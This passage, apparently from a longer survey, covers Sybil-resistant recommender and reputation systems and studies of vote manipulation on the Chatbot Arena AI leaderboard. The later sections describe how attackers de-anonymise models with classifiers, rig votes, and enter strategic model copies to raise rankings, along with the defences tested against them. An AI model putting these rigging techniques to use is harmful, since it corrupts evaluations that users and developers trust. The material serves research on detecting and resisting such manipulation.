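3. Limit the rater's influence on the next item so that the worst possible damage is no more than this credit plus a small starting allowance.

The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of false accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage it will accept. (This c is unrelated to the corruption budget C.) An account can do more damage than its allowance only after it has improved other predictions by at least the difference. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c in net damage, even if most raters are dishonest.

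Suppose the system measures damage by squared error, with c = 1 and n = 1,000. If it predicts a 50% chance that Alice will like a film, a new account can move that prediction only to about 50.1%. If she likes the film, the account's allowance roughly doubles. A rater who is always right therefore needs about ten ratings to gain full influence, or three or four more if the system must withstand ten times as many false accounts. Honest newcomers have little influence during this time, so the system wastes some of their information.

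Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most of order log(n/c), and that any system with the same protection must sometimes lose that much. An honest but imperfect rater is hard to distinguish from someone guessing at random until both have rated many items. The loss grows without limit as n does, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of false accounts. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker might submit ratings that do little harm at first but distort later predictions.

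### DSybil

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for items that are either good or bad, such as news stories. Alice reads one recommended story per round and reports whether it was good. Other people's votes can only be positive, and each account starts with no trust. In units where 1 is the threshold for a trusted recommendation, each round works like this:

1. Add up the trust of each story's voters. If any story has a total of at least 1, recommend one of these stories. Otherwise, recommend a story at random.
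2. If a randomly chosen story is good, divide half a unit of trust among its voters who have none, then double the trust of all its voters.
3. If the recommended story is bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.

Accounts gain no trust by voting for a good story that already had enough trust, so false ones cannot gain trust by voting for stories that Alice would have read anyway.

The defence relies on guides, who are honest users with tastes like Alice's. Let D be the smallest number of guides whose votes cover a fixed share of the good stories, say 60%, and let M be the largest number of false accounts that vote on any one story. Whenever Alice finds a good story at random and one of these D guides voted for it, that guide's trust at least doubles. Trust can never exceed 2, so these doublings happen only about D log M times. False accounts also gain trust from good random finds,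 but they lose at least half a unit of it each time they get Alice to read a bad story above the threshold. The total number of bad recommendations is therefore of order D log M, and Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in this setting.

For example, suppose at least half of all stories are good, five guides cover 60% of the good ones, and up to ten billion false accounts vote on each story. The bound is then about 1,200 bad recommendations over Alice's whole time on the site. Ten times as many false accounts would add only about 100. One test simulated an attack of this size on a year of votes from the news site Digg, with an average of 1,239 honest voters per story. About 12% of recommendations were bad, or 4% if Alice had used DSybil for a month before the attack began.

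DSybil can tolerate an unlimited number of false accounts over time, but not on a single story, so it does not contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. To limit M, the number of false accounts voting on one story, Yu and colleagues suggest that once a story has too many votes, every voter's computer should have to solve a one-minute puzzle each week. An attacker would then need about a million computers to cast ten billion votes.

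Both systems check what others report against Alice's own experience, much as a learner uses verified rewards. They therefore work only if she stays long enough to give feedback, and a platform cannot apply them to one-time visitors.

### Guarantees for groups of honest users

Research on collaborative learning with dishonest participants predates the published guarantees of either system. *Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) studies a bandit problem with many users, a fixed fraction of whom are honest. The honest users form coalitions whose members would expect the same quality from the same product at the same time. That quality may change over time, and dishonest users may do anything.

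Their algorithm brings the average regret per honest user below any chosen positive constant. The time this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, while earlier methods needed time proportional to the size itself. The theorem does not guarantee that average regret falls to zero. It also assumes that a fixed fraction of accounts are honest, which fails if an attacker can keep adding accounts.

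Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, gives a guarantee for every group of honest users at once, without requiring honest users to be a majority. In each round, two users have an opportunity to interact, and the protocol decides whether they should. One of the "users" can also be a film or a restaurant. With N users, T rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, the total payoff of any honest group is at least what it would have earned by interacting only within the group, minus a loss of order

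$$\sqrt[3]{N T^2}$$

The protocol keeps a probability of interaction for every pair of users, starting at 1. After each round, an online learning algorithm raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. If an honest group were doing much worse than it could on its own, raising the probabilities within the group and lowering those with outsiders would clearly improve its results. The algorithm would already have found that improvement, so no honest group can stay far behind for long.

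If each user has k = T/N rounds, each false account adds a loss of order k^(2/3), shared among the honest users. Christiano proves that a loss of at least order √k per dishonest user is unavoidable. If 90% of accounts are false, the average honest user loses about 10k^(2/3), ignoring constants. For k = 1,000, this is about as large as k, so the bound is uninformative. For k = 1,000,000, it is about 10% of k.

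The guarantee covers every honest group, so it protects the 100 users who really prefer ad B, whereas in the model of Kwon and colleagues they are sacrificed to the majority. But the protocol only accepts or rejects proposed interactions. It can identify an ad as worth showing to someone, but it does not find the best of several hundred good ads.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes are used to produce an accurate ranking rather than to maximise a reward, so this is not a bandit problem, but it raises the same question of how much harm false accounts can do.

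An attacker first has to work out which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models. The attacker then votes for the favoured model whenever it appears. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. Casting those votes took 206,000 prompts, because the model appeared in only about 1.5% of comparisons. Moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

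Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Chatbot Arena calculates all ratings together, so a vote between two other models can lower a rival's rating. With 20,000 false votes, slightly over 1% of the total, voting in every comparison raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when voting only in comparisons that included the favoured model.

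Both studies ran their attacks offline, and at the time of the first, the site knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking.

### What the defences achieved

The leaderboard study estimates the cost of an attack that needs N actions as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where m is the number of actions allowed per account. Training the classifier costs about $440, which is almost the whole cost if one account can vote without limit. Login raises the price of an account, and a rate limit lowers m. With 50 prompts per account, the attack on first place would need 4,120 accounts. If the limit is 50 per day, though, 412 accounts could finish in ten days. The study did not measure the effect of login or rate limits on real attackers, so these savings depend on what accounts cost.

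Another option is to ignore repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. But the extra cost may be much lower, because Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised models from their answers to new prompts. On the real site, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 out of 30 such answers for each of three models.

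The studies also tested ways of detecting suspicious votes:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend anyone who repeats the same choice 100 times in a row | Removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who otherwise always abstained |
| Flag users whose votes differ from normal voting patterns | Detection fell to 20% when the attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally, which cost it less than 15% of its gain |
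| Publish a slightly altered ranking to expose attackers who copy it | Improved detection, but made the public ranking less accurate |
| Discard votes against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning | The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten |

The first two defences check each account separately, so they weaken if the attacker spreads its votes over many accounts. A filter that discards unlikely votes works without identifiers, but it also removes honest votes. If a model really wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter deletes all its losses, and the model appears to win every time.

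Newer work confirms that small numbers of votes matter. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many forged votes a claim that one model beats another can withstand. For clearly separated models, the claim can withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes in a dataset of about 1.8 million. The claim that GPT-4o beats GPT-4 Turbo can withstand 345, and for the closest pairs the method cannot guarantee any tolerance.

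Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. They found that fewer than 2,000 strategic votes raised many models by two or three places, and 10,000 raised some by up to 20. They also found attacks that require no false votes. A model's supporters can write all their prompts in a language it handles unusually well and then vote honestly. A developer can also enter copies of a model that usually loses to the favoured model but often beats the favoured model's rivals, which raised some models by up to 15 places. Identifying voters does not stop the extra copies, and checking for dishonest votes would not detect the choice of language.

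### The cost to privacy

Stronger identification can drive honest users away. Yu and colleagues warn that checking passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns and deters people. They also warn that text-message checks fail if phone accounts are cheap. The leaderboard study adds that people may use Chatbot Arena differently once they have to log in, so their votes may no longer reflect ordinary use.

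An identity check lowers α only if it removes a larger share of false accounts than of honest ones. Suppose a platform with 90,000 honest users and 10,000 bots introduces a phone check that stops half the bots but drives away 60% of the honest users. The bots' share rises from 10% to about 12%, and the platform loses most of its data.

Anonymous use also weakens the defence. If people regularly delete their cookies, someone who sees an ad 100 times may look like 20 users who each saw it five times. Even if the bots delete theirs too, so that α stays at 10%, the gap between the worst-case trimmed means for ads A and B shrinks from 0.079 (0.590 and 0.511) to 0.013 (0.558 and 0.545).

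A platform can link a user's records without knowing who the user is, because linking requires only a lasting pseudonym. In DSybil, for example, each account can sign its votes with a cryptographic key that it generates itself, and Christiano's protocol can also use digital signatures. But anyone can generate a million keys, so keeping α low also requires some limit on how many pseudonyms one person can obtain. Most of the loss of privacy comes from that limit.
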